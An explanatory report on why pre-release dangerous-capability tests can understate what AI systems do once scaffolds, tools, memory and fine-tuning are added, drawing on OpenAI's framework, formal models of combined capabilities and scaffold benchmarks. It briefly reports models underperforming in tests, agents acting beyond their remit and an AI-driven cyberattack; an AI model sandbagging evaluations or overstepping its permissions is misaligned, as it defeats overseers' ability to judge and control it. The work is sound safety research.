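# AI capabilities combined after evaluation through scaffolds, tools, memory and fine-tuning

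## What is tested before release and what can be added afterwards

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. People usually use a model as part of a system, which also includes the software, data and permissions around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

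Developers usually test a model for dangerous capabilities before they release it, and the system around it goes on changing after that. Developers, firms and users attach new software, connect new data and sometimes train the model further. Any technique that improves a model after its main training run counts as a post-training enhancement, and Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from such techniques and from extra computing power at the time of use. The trained model as it stands on the day of the test is the base model. (Engineers often keep that term for the product of the first training stage, before a model learns to follow instructions; the wider sense includes that later training.)

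### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to serious harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, distinguishes this potential from actual harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and which filters act on the output. OpenAI has published its procedure for measuring this potential, and the steps are fairly typical.

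OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each area, OpenAI starts by describing how the harm might occur and what a model would need to be able to do. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full production cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to tools and equipment.

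Testers cannot give novices a model and count how many of them make a pathogen, so they choose a task that stands in for the threat and set in advance a score (an "indicative threshold") that would suggest the model has reached the level in question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model on 3 September, gives an example. OpenAI hypothesizes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the kind that textbooks leave out. One of its four tests for the High level therefore consists of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The threshold is 31%, roughly what the 80th-percentile expert scored, and Astra scored 55.78%.

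The other results were less clear. Astra scored 41.36% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. On a third test, with a threshold of 80%, it answered 63.33% of the questions correctly but refused many others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid mistaking reluctance for ignorance, the score rose to 90%, so whether Astra exceeded the threshold depended on how refusals were counted. With refusals counted as correct, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests. OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution and says that laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion. That caution seems right, because the conclusion infers laboratory skill from quiz answers, and then infers from that skill what someone else could do with the model's help.

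Each area gets its own rating. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in self-improvement, while o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI judged under the framework, fell short of High in all three. Single-capability tests like these measure one capability or domain against its own threshold. Other companies work in much the same way. In 2025 twelve of them published or updated such frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues find that most concentrate on weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. The ratings feed into "if-then" commitments, under which the developer adds security, restricts access or holds the release back if a model crosses a threshold. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests for highly consequential release decisions.

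A score also depends on the evaluated configuration, which is the model together with the exact prompts, tools, memory and computing budget that the testers gave it. A careless choice of these can make a strong model look weak, so testers work on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, keeping the best of many attempts, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It estimates that such methods can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. OpenAI's framework likewise calls for the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that hardly ever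 refuses. Developers therefore do take into account that people will build on a model. But OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because techniques keep improving after the test.

Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evaluation gap" between tests and real-world use, with three sources. First, many benchmarks do not measure the skill they claim to measure. A model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut, and in experiments models have also performed worse in tests than in other contexts. Second, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one experiment, researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third,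 no set of tests can cover every use. For example, some safety training fails when a user rephrases a harmful request in the past tense.

According to the same account, tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark. A developer misled in this way takes precautions it did not need. Safety testers worry about the opposite error, where tests understate what a system can do, and additions after release are one way this can happen.

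### The additions

A **scaffold** is the software around a model that feeds it prompts, carries out its actions and returns the results. Adding one does not change the model's weights. Many papers call a scaffold a harness, and some count the tools as part of it. For example, a holiday-planning program might prompt the model for a list of steps, run each one, return the results to the model and repeat until the itinerary is finished.

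**Tool access** is the permission and technical means to use outside software. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can get the answer by writing a two-line program and running it in a code interpreter. The weights have not changed here either, and the model itself is no better at arithmetic, but the combined system of model and interpreter is.

With **retrieval**, software fetches documents from an outside store and adds them to the model's input. For example, an office assistant might look up the parental leave page in the staff handbook before it answers. The model has not learned the handbook, so without the lookup it would have to guess.

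**Memory** is anything that carries information from one step or session to a later one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job reached that limit, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to compress the work so far into a summary, which could lose why an earlier repair had failed. With Astra, Codex can keep running notes and search the older material. OpenAI released this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks. Users who never changed their settings would then have a system with a longer memory but the same weights.

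Unlike the other additions, **fine-tuning** changes the model's weights. It trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as when a hospital trains a general model on radiological images. Comparing the weights before and after release would therefore reveal fine-tuning but none of the other additions. People also combine these additions. An assistant with notes, a browser and access to a company's files has three of them even without fine-tuning, and together they may allow an outcome that none of them allows alone.

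### Who can make them, and what the developer still controls

The developer itself adds a good deal after release. It can in principle see every request that reaches its servers, and it can retrain the model, tighten a filter or switch the service off. It can also decide who gets access to which capabilities. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and later to defenders more widely. This arrangement works only for a model that its developer hosts.

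The same developer can change the system quickly. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser, connected tools, recurring tasks and helper agents to delegate to. OpenAI ran new tests of how well dots resist manipulation, follow their instructions and respond to monitoring. One test gave the agent a series of tasks in a single persistent environment. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of samples contained an action beyond the agent's remit, and with ten, 19.7% did, though none of these actions was severe. For dangerous capabilities, however, the dots appendix restates Astra's ratings in biology and cybersecurity and refers to the earlier tests. This matters little in cybersecurity, where Astra is already rated Critical, the top level. But its biology rating could still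 rise one level, and the appendix has no entry for self-improvement, the one area where Astra was rated below High.

A firm that builds a product on a model usually accesses the model through an API, which lets the firm's software send requests to the developer's. Some developers also let firms fine-tune a hosted model. The developer can see the requests, the replies and any training examples the firm uploads, but not the code that determines the next request, the databases that supply text for the requests, or what the firm's software does with the replies. The developer can refuse a request, end the firm's access or replace the model, but the firm owns the product.

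Ordinary users can add less to a model, but they can still write prompts, upload files, switch on memory and link their email, and a user with some programming skill can write a scaffold over a weekend. Developers can read what passes through their services, and they frequently close accounts when they find criminal activity. A user who splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces is much harder to spot.

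Once someone downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, the developer cannot see what they do with it. They can run it in private, fine-tune away its safety training and attach any tools they like. Hosting sites can delete the files, which deters casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues say that a release cannot be undone, and the developer cannot fix copies it does not run. Someone who stole a model's weights would be in the same position, though nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. However, the people with the most freedom to modify a model usually start from a weaker one. The best open-weight models were estimated to trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

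Developers' rules for reviewing a model again mostly depend on what the developers themselves do. Under its framework, OpenAI reviews a model again when it enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features, if the change means that the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. A customer's new scaffold does not by itself trigger a review. To account for such changes, OpenAI commits to monitoring how elicitation techniques develop and reassessing its tests as needed.

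### One model, six months on

Suppose a developer trains a harmless general-purpose model called Fern, and suppose the outcome it wants to rule out is that Fern could run a commercial greenhouse with no grower present. It sets two tests. On 200 written questions about greenhouse problems the threshold is 70%, the score of experienced growers, and Fern gets 58%. On a simulated control panel Fern must keep the plants alive through a simulated day; the threshold is 10 successes in 20 runs, and Fern manages 3. The developer releases it as a hosted service with no special precautions. Half a year later the picture is this:

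| Part of the system | Test day | Six months later | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 1.0 | Version 1.0 on the developer's servers; elsewhere, a copy with further training on 3,000 greenhouse logs | The developer, who published the weights in month five, and a growers' club that downloaded them |
| Instructions | One page from the testers | Twelve pages from a veteran grower | A seed firm |
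| Scaffold | A loop that stops after 30 steps | A program that wakes Fern every ten minutes and has a second copy check each decision | The seed firm |
| Tools | A simulated control panel | Real vents, pumps and thermometers; an account for ordering supplies | The seed firm; the ordering account came from one of its customers |
| Retrieval | None | An archive of crop diseases | The seed firm |
| Memory | None between runs | Notes that last the whole season | The developer, by a new default in month two |
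| Computing budget | Ten minutes a task | Whatever the customer will pay for | The customers |

The seed firm can truthfully tell its customers that it uses the same weights the developer tested. The developer might notice that the firm sends a request every ten minutes, and could cut it off, but it doesn't know what the growers' club is doing. Under a rule like OpenAI's, publishing the weights could trigger another review of Fern, and so might the new memory if someone judged it a significant feature. The disease archive and the ten-minute program would not trigger one.

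None of this establishes that Fern can now run a greenhouse. It may still mistake mildew for dust, in which case a season's notes will only preserve the error. Or its failures on the control panel may have come mostly from the 30-step limit, which has been removed. The 58% and the 3 in 20 remain true of the configuration that produced them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's rules, objects that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while safety testing is meant to find an upper bound. Fern's developer needed to know that the model could not do something, but it has only a record of one test in which the model did not do it, under conditions that mostly no longer apply. What can the developer infer about the later system from that result?

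## How separate capabilities can combine into a new one

The conclusions Fern's developer can draw from a low test score depend on why the later system does more than the tested one. An addition may reveal an ability the model already had, supply one it lacked, or combine abilities that could do no harm separately. It may also add no new ability but make the system reliable enough to finish a long task. Experiments can partly distinguish these cases.

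### Four reasons a system may do more than its model did

Suppose Fern failed most of its runs at the control panel because it acted on the first reading it noticed. Someone adds an instruction to list every reading before acting, and the success rate triples. The instruction contains nothing about plants, so Fern must have learned the horticulture during training, and the instruction only revealed it. If so, the tested configuration should also succeed occasionally, given enough attempts. Quite different changes, such as another prompt or a few training examples, should bring out the same ability.

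Suppose a new mould spreads after Fern's training has ended. No prompt can make Fern name a disease that nobody had described by then, but the seed firm's archive of crop diseases can supply the name. The tested configuration, which lacks the archive, should fail on every attempt, and the later system should fail again if the archive is removed.

A new ability can also come from joining existing ones. Fern can recognise a magnesium shortage, and its ordering account lets it buy anything in a supplier's catalogue, but restocking the right fertiliser takes both. A tester can show this by running Fern without the account, then the account with a simple timer that reorders last month's goods, then Fern with the account. If the magnesium arrives only in the combined set-up, neither part had the ability on its own.

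A growing season also takes thousands of decisions, and a system that gets 95 in 100 right may still lose the crop. If a second copy of Fern catches most of the mistakes, scores on long tasks rise steeply, while scores on short tasks barely change because they were already high. If unreliability was the problem, the failures before the second copy was added should be spread over many different steps. Failures concentrated at one step probably mean that Fern lacks an ability needed there.

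It is hard to tell whether a tool reveals a capability the model already had or supplies a new one, since nobody can give a model unlimited attempts. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, approached this problem with a proof and an experiment, both about code interpreters. The proof uses a problem whose solution requires one value of a random function, which is a fixed table with no pattern in it. A model with access to the function can look the value up, but without access it has to guess, and it will guess a value of 20 binary digits correctly about once in a million attempts. Lin and Xu also argue that a few dozen tokens of code (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) can check ten million numbers, while a model that checks them one by one in prose runs out of room.

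Lin and Xu took 512 of the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics and gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 256 attempts at each, with and without an interpreter. It solved 15.4% of the problems only with the interpreter and 1.8% only without it. The gap did not close with more attempts. It should have closed if the interpreter had merely made an existing ability easier to bring out. Even on problems that depended little on standard computation, the model with the interpreter led by about 9% after 256 attempts.

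Some of the 15.4% may come from training rather than the interpreter, because the version with the interpreter had also been trained on 10,000 maths problems, while Lin and Xu label the comparison model plain Qwen3-8B. Also, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, but it can still solve the problem for a user who can run it ten thousand times and check the answers easily.

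Lin and Xu also read through the model's solutions to see what it used the interpreter for. In one, the model reduced a geometry problem to an equation and then wrote a program to search for solutions. Neither ability could have solved the problem alone. In another, the model already knew how to solve the problem and used the interpreter for tedious algebra where it might have made a mistake. They don't count how often each pattern occurs, but the examples show that one tool can help in several ways. It therefore makes more sense to ask why a system achieved a particular outcome than to sort additions into four categories.

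### Spera's model of joint conditions

Tests of separate parts are least useful when an addition joins abilities, because the parts contain nothing to find. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a formal model of this case. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, treats each capability as a point, such as reading a file or looking up a customer. Rules connect the points. A rule has a set of conditions and a set of results, and it fires only when all its conditions are present at once. (Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, each arrow runs from one point to one other.)

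A computer can quickly find every capability a system can reach. It starts with the capabilities the system has, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of the starting set A, written cl(A). The process always ends because each round except the last adds at least one capability.

Spera illustrates this with a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. In the first round, understanding the request enables flight search, hotel search and a visa check. In the second, the two searches and the profile together enable price optimisation. In the third, prices and visa clearance enable the flight booking, while prices alone enable the hotel booking. The fourth round adds the itinerary, insurance and local recommendations, and in the fifth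 the two bookings and the insurance together enable a discounted package. The assistant ends with twelve capabilities, and someone who looked only at the first two would probably not have predicted the discounted package.

To bring in safety, someone has to name the forbidden capabilities. A starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

The smallest interesting case has three capabilities: reading files, sending data over a network, and leaking a file. Call them read, send and leak. There is a single rule, that read and send together enable leak, and leak is forbidden. An assistant that can only read files can open the payroll but has no way to get it out of the building. One that can only send data has nothing secret to send. In the notation of the model:

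- cl({read}) = {read}, which is safe
- cl({send}) = {send}, which is safe
- cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}, which is unsafe

Spera's example has the same structure but uses abstract letters in place of files and networks. It proves his main theorem, that sets A and B can each be safe while the combined set is unsafe. One example is enough because the theorem is only that such sets exist. It does not imply that all, or even most, combinations are dangerous. How often real add-ons form such pairs is an empirical question.

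A model with only one-to-one dependencies, where every rule has a single condition, cannot show how two safe systems combine to produce a forbidden capability. In such a model, anything the combined system can reach lies at the end of a chain of single steps that starts at one capability. That capability belonged to A or to B, so A or B could already reach the same thing alone. Someone drawing the leak as a one-to-one arrow could either draw it from read to leak, which raises a false alarm about every assistant that opens files, or leave it out and miss the danger. Spera concedes that one can add an artificial point for "read and send together", but someone then has to know in advance that this pair matters, and the artificial point itself needs a joint condition.

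Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, a follow-up, rewrites the theorem as one line of ordinary logic: if p and q, then r. A database that contains only p does not yield r, and neither does one that contains only q, but the merged database does. (Datalog is a language for such rules.)

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion with agents, meaning language models that act through a computer and receive the results. They construct two kinds of agent, senders and receivers. A sender transmits one number and stops. A receiver makes a dangerous request if its own number arrives, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, because senders never request anything and a lone receiver gets no messages. Sender 7 is also safe with receiver 8, but pairing it with receiver 7 leads to the dangerous request.

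No list of approved agents can therefore allow every safe pair and block every harmful one. Sender 7 is safe with receiver 8, and sender 8 is safe with receiver 7, so all four agents belong on the list. But the list then also allows the harmful pair of sender 7 and receiver 7. A cautious list that bans every receiver would still prevent the harm, but it would also ban many safe pairs. This case differs from the leaked file because the receiver contained the dangerous request all along and the message only revealed it, whereas file reading contains no hidden leak.

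Because of joint conditions, a new capability can add more to a system that already has more. Adding send to a system with no capabilities gives it one, while adding send to a system that can already read files gives it two, send and leak. Spera claims as a general theorem that gains from new capabilities diminish, and he bases a guarantee about choosing capabilities on that claim, but his own three-point example is a counterexample. His theorem about safety does not depend on the claim and still holds.

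Spera also describes how to prepare for combinations in advance by listing the minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if they lose any one member. This works because, in the model, removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe. A group of agents is then unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a set on the list. In the leaked-file example, the list is {read, send} and {leak}. Checking whether a given set belongs on the list isn't computationally hard, although Spera says it is in general. One computes the closure of the set, then drops each member in turn and computes again. The difficulty is that the list can be very long. If an attack has ten stages and either of two tools can do each stage, the list has 1,024 combinations of tools.

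### How common joint conditions are, and how well the model fits

To see whether joint conditions occur in practice, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that use several tools, drawn from two public datasets. ToolBench G3 contains records of agents calling online services in 49 categories, and TaskBench DAG contains tasks broken into tool calls, with the dependencies between calls marked. He found at least one joint condition in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench).

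A joint condition is any step that needs two or more capabilities at once, such as a price comparison that needs both flights and hotels. Nobody marked any capability in these records as forbidden, so 42.6% is not an estimate of how many tasks were dangerous. Both datasets also consist of multi-tool tasks, where joint conditions are presumably more common than in everyday use.

The count itself is also uncertain. Spera used the dataset's own labels for TaskBench, but for ToolBench a program inferred the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that does not measure how often the program was right, and Spera concedes that it may have over- or undercounted. He planned to repeat the study on two more datasets but had no results for them yet. In the follow-up, he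 attributes the same percentages to customer-service sessions in a telecom deployment. The original account is much more detailed and probably correct, but the number remains provisional until someone replicates it.

Spera also ran planning programs over the records. In 21.4% of the cases with joint conditions, a planner limited to one-to-one dependencies started a step before all its conditions were met. This happened when parallel branches of a task finished at different times. The planner treated one condition as enough, which corresponds to the false alarm about file reading. The experiment did not measure how often a one-to-one model fails to flag a danger.

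He acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians worked out in the 1970s how rules with several conditions behave, and security researchers have studied for decades how permissions that look harmless can add up to a dangerous one. He claims that his precise version for AI agents is new. The proof is short, but that is no objection to it. How well the model fits real systems is a harder question.

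In the model, a system either has a capability or lacks it, and it never loses one that it has. Spera acknowledges in the follow-up that the framework does not directly cover capabilities that are uncertain, revocable or dependent on context. Suppose an assistant reads the payroll on Monday, loses its file access that evening and gets network access on Tuesday. If the model counts both kinds of access as capabilities the assistant has had, then the assistant can leak the payroll in the model. A real assistant could do so only if something, such as a memory, carried the text over to Tuesday.

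Adding a capability can also interfere with existing ones, which a closure doesn't capture because it can only grow as capabilities are added. Qwen3-8B solved 1.8% of the maths problems without the interpreter but not with it, though some of those may be due to chance. The rule about leaks also assumes that the model can find the right file and copy its contents into a message. A fuller rule would make that competence a third condition. A test of a model that lacks it would find no leak even with both tools attached, but a better prompt or further training could later meet that condition.

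The most serious practical limit is that someone has to write the rules first, and a missing rule makes a dangerous system look safe. Spera leaves learning the rules from records of use as an open problem. The customer-service example in Spera's *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) shows that writing them by hand is harder than it looks. The paper describes three agents that handle billing, service and payments for a telecom company, with twelve capabilities and six rules. Spera calls each agent safe alone, but says the billing and payment agents together can export customers' account data in bulk.

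But under his rules, an agent that can classify a customer's request can read billing records. If it can also look up the customer, it can read payment records, and the two kinds of record together enable the bulk export. Classification and lookup are therefore safe separately but unsafe together, and all three agents start with both, so each reaches the forbidden export alone. Permission to read two kinds of record also may not amount to the ability to export them in bulk. The closure procedure cannot settle that, because it takes the rules as given.

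### When capabilities come in degrees

Real systems' capabilities are rarely all-or-nothing. Fern might read its control panel correctly 95% of the time, or 40%. Spera lists a version with probabilities as future work, but simple arithmetic is enough to show how capabilities combine when each one works only some of the time.

Take a task with five steps, all of which must succeed. Assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of finishing the task is then the product of the five separate chances. Suppose the system succeeds at four of the steps 95% of the time and at the remaining one 5% of the time:

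0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

The whole task succeeds about 4% of the time. Now an addition raises the weak step to 95% and leaves everything else alone:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The task now succeeds about 77% of the time, 19 times as often as before. A tester who ran the earlier system 20 times had a 44% chance of seeing no successes, while the later system would succeed in 15 or 16 of 20 runs on average. The calculation is the same whether the addition revealed an existing ability at the weak step or supplied a new one. If a person did that step by hand, the task would succeed 81% of the time, which is how often the other four steps all succeed.

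If every chance is either 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when all of them are 1, which is a rule with joint conditions. Multiplying the chances also produces the growing returns seen in the three-point example. If two of the five steps had been at 5%, raising one of them to 95% would have moved the whole task from 0.2% to 4%, and a tester might well have judged the addition nearly useless. The same addition adds 73 percentage points when the other steps already work.

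If a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 36% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99% raises the completion rate to about 82%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, which a small test could easily miss.

All of this assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is often false. Some tasks are harder than others at every step. Suppose a system gets every step right on half of its five-step tasks and every step wrong on the other half. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the five rates gives a completion rate of about 3%, but the system finishes half its tasks. Failures can also be linked within one task, because a model that misreads the goal will probably fail at several steps for that reason. Spera encounters this problem too, noting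 that the calculation becomes harder when rules depend on the same earlier capabilities, which he regards as the usual case.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps also gives a misleading estimate when a task can be completed in more than one way. A system that notices a failed step may retry it or work around it, so it can still complete the task even if one step has a low success rate.

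The jump in the five-step example occurs whether or not the steps succeed independently. A task cannot succeed more often than its weakest step, so before the addition the task succeeds at most 5% of the time. Afterwards each of the five steps fails in 5% of runs, so even if no two failures fall in the same run, only 25% of runs fail, and the task succeeds at least 75% of the time. These bounds hold only if 95% and 5% are the steps' success rates during complete runs of the task. Testers who check each step separately usually start it from a clean input. In a complete run, the third step starts from the second step's output, and an error in that output too small to count as a failure can lower the third step's success rate from 95% to 40%.

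## Scaffolds and tools

A small error does less damage if it is caught before the next step, so most scaffolds run the model in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and decides what to do next. In 2024, such loops raised two low scores on cybersecurity tests to high ones. By 2026, however, careful comparisons found that switching from one good scaffold to another often changes very little.

### The agent loop

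Suppose the seed firm wants Fern to dry out a damp greenhouse before morning. The work might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends Fern the goal and a list of tools, and asks for a plan. Without one, a model may act on the first reading it notices, or do half the job and forget the rest.
2. Fern writes a request to read the humidity in bay 3. The scaffold recognises this as a tool call and runs it. Tools make up for the fact that a model can only write text and cannot measure anything or move a vent by itself.
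3. The scaffold adds the result to Fern's input and calls the model again. Fern's training contains nothing about tonight's humidity, so without this step it would have to guess whether the vent had opened or jammed.
4. Something checks the outcome. It might be a humidity limit in the software, or a second copy of Fern that sees only the goal and the readings. A check makes up for mistakes the model doesn't notice.
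5. If the check fails, the scaffold reports the failure and Fern tries again, perhaps in a different way. Retrying makes up for unreliability.
6. The scaffold can hand part of the job to another copy of Fern, which might read a 400-page pump manual and return two sentences. This makes up for the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

The loop repeats until the check passes, Fern declares the job finished or the budget runs out. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds less visible work to this list, such as interpreting malformed output and summarising earlier steps when the input gets too long. It also points out that the model keeps nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts back into its input.

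Not every scaffold has all six parts. mini-SWE-agent, a small program for software repair, gives the model a single tool, a command line, and leaves it to do almost everything else. A strong model can plan, test its own work and try again without being prompted, so the system may still have a part that the scaffold lacks.

### What retrying is worth

Take a task with ten steps, and suppose the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It finishes the task about once in a thousand attempts:

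0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Now let the scaffold try each step up to three times, with a checker that always recognises success. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 12.5% of the time, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time:

0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The system now finishes the task about 26% of the time, although the model is no better at any single step. With five tries a step it would finish about 73% of the time. Restarting the whole task instead would take about 310 complete attempts to reach a 26% chance of at least one success, whereas the loop needs at most 30 tries at single steps.

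Most of this gain depends on the checker. If it accepts a fifth of the failed tries, the system finishes the task about 8% of the time. If it accepts half of them, the rate falls to 1.5%, and if it accepts everything, the rate returns to 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that a second try has the same chance of success as the first. If Fern can't recognise mildew, it will fail on the third try for the same reason as on the first. Fern can also repeat only some steps, such as reading a thermometer. It can't redo the watering of a seedling tray, because it can't take the water back out.

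Retrying should therefore help most where a machine can easily and reliably check whether a step worked and nothing is lost if it failed. This is often true of programming, where a programmer can run the tests again, but usually not of laboratory work. Nearly all the evidence about scaffolds comes from software and computer security, so it may overstate how much a loop would add in biology.

### Two low scores from 2024

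*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) presented a set of tests for the security risks and capabilities of language models. Some of the tests asked models to find and exploit errors in how programs handle memory. According to SC Media's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, the models scored low and none came close to passing.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, which searches for unknown flaws in software, described Project Naptime. They wanted models to reproduce a human security researcher's systematic approach. According to the trade site Cloud Wars, the project's principles are space for reasoning, interaction with the program under study, specialised tools, perfect verification and a strategy for sampling several attempts. The tools included a code browser, a debugger and the programming language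 Python. These are largely the parts of the agent loop, and "perfect verification" corresponds to the reliable checker in the retry calculation.

thenote.app's *Project Naptime*, a summary of the project, reports top scores on one group of the CyberSecEval 2 tests, about buffer overflows, and better scores on another, about advanced memory corruption. The low scores had therefore reflected the way of testing at least as much as the models. But Naptime changed several things at once, so these results can't show how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the extra attempts.

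InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a contestant solves a security problem to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes about a hundred practice challenges in an isolated environment, where an agent can run commands and submit flags. Software checks each submitted flag against the correct one, so the agent always learns whether it has succeeded. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, noted that people and agents can rarely solve such a puzzle in one attempt.

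Phuong and colleagues reported a score of 29% on a set of hacking puzzles in 2024, and Abramovich and colleagues reported 72% on the same set later that year. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using a design they emphasise was plain. They tried different prompting strategies, installed more tools and allowed several attempts. With their best prompt, the model planned, then alternated between reasoning and acting, and solved many of the puzzles in one or two turns. They concluded that earlier testers had not brought out all that the models could do.

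The three teams did not use the same models, so the scaffold can't account for all 66 points between the first score and the last. Allowing several attempts also makes the test easier to pass. Still, later results showed within months that 29% was not the limit of what language models could do on these puzzles. Today the puzzles mainly suit weaker systems, such as the small models that *Evaluating Context Segmentation* tested on them in September 2026.

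In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group connected Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to existing security software through a standard interface for tools. It divided the work among several copies of the model and left a few important decisions to people. Most of the tools were ordinary, and the group's own engineering work was mainly to connect them. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The account is Anthropic's own and doesn't compare the model's performance with and without this setup, so it doesn't show how much the setup added.

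### How much the choice of scaffold matters

By 2026 anyone could download a capable scaffold, and several groups tried to measure whether the choice of scaffold mattered. Most used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and its repair must pass tests that it cannot see.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, provided the models are about equally good. The largest differences they cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the same models in two scaffolds on 50 software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 68% of them in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. The differences in their other examples are smaller. On a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5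 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, and adding a helper that only searches code raised several models' scores by about two points.

Gaps of 34 points on 50 tasks are too large to be luck. But the leaderboard compared two complete programs that differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference mattered. Zhang and colleagues therefore built three scaffolds of their own. The minimal one never compresses the model's input, retries or checks. The improved one compresses the input, describes the tools more briefly and retries failed tool calls. The full one also checks each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. They ran three models on 100 bugs, twice in each scaffold, and these were the average success rates:

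| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold made a difference of at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as the models. That ratio can't be generalized far, because they chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard. Including a much weaker model would have made the ratio far smaller.

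Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, criticise most such comparisons for omitting a simple control, a second run of the same set-up. They cite an experiment in which ten unchanged runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. In their own study, they ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three everyday scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). All seven attempted the 45 hardest bugs, and four also attempted about 445 others.

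On the larger set, the statistics rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was within 2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. On the hard bugs, changing the scaffold altered the result for 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same model in the same scaffold, while changing the model altered 26%. Eight of the 45 hard bugs were not fixed by any model in any scaffold in the first round of runs.

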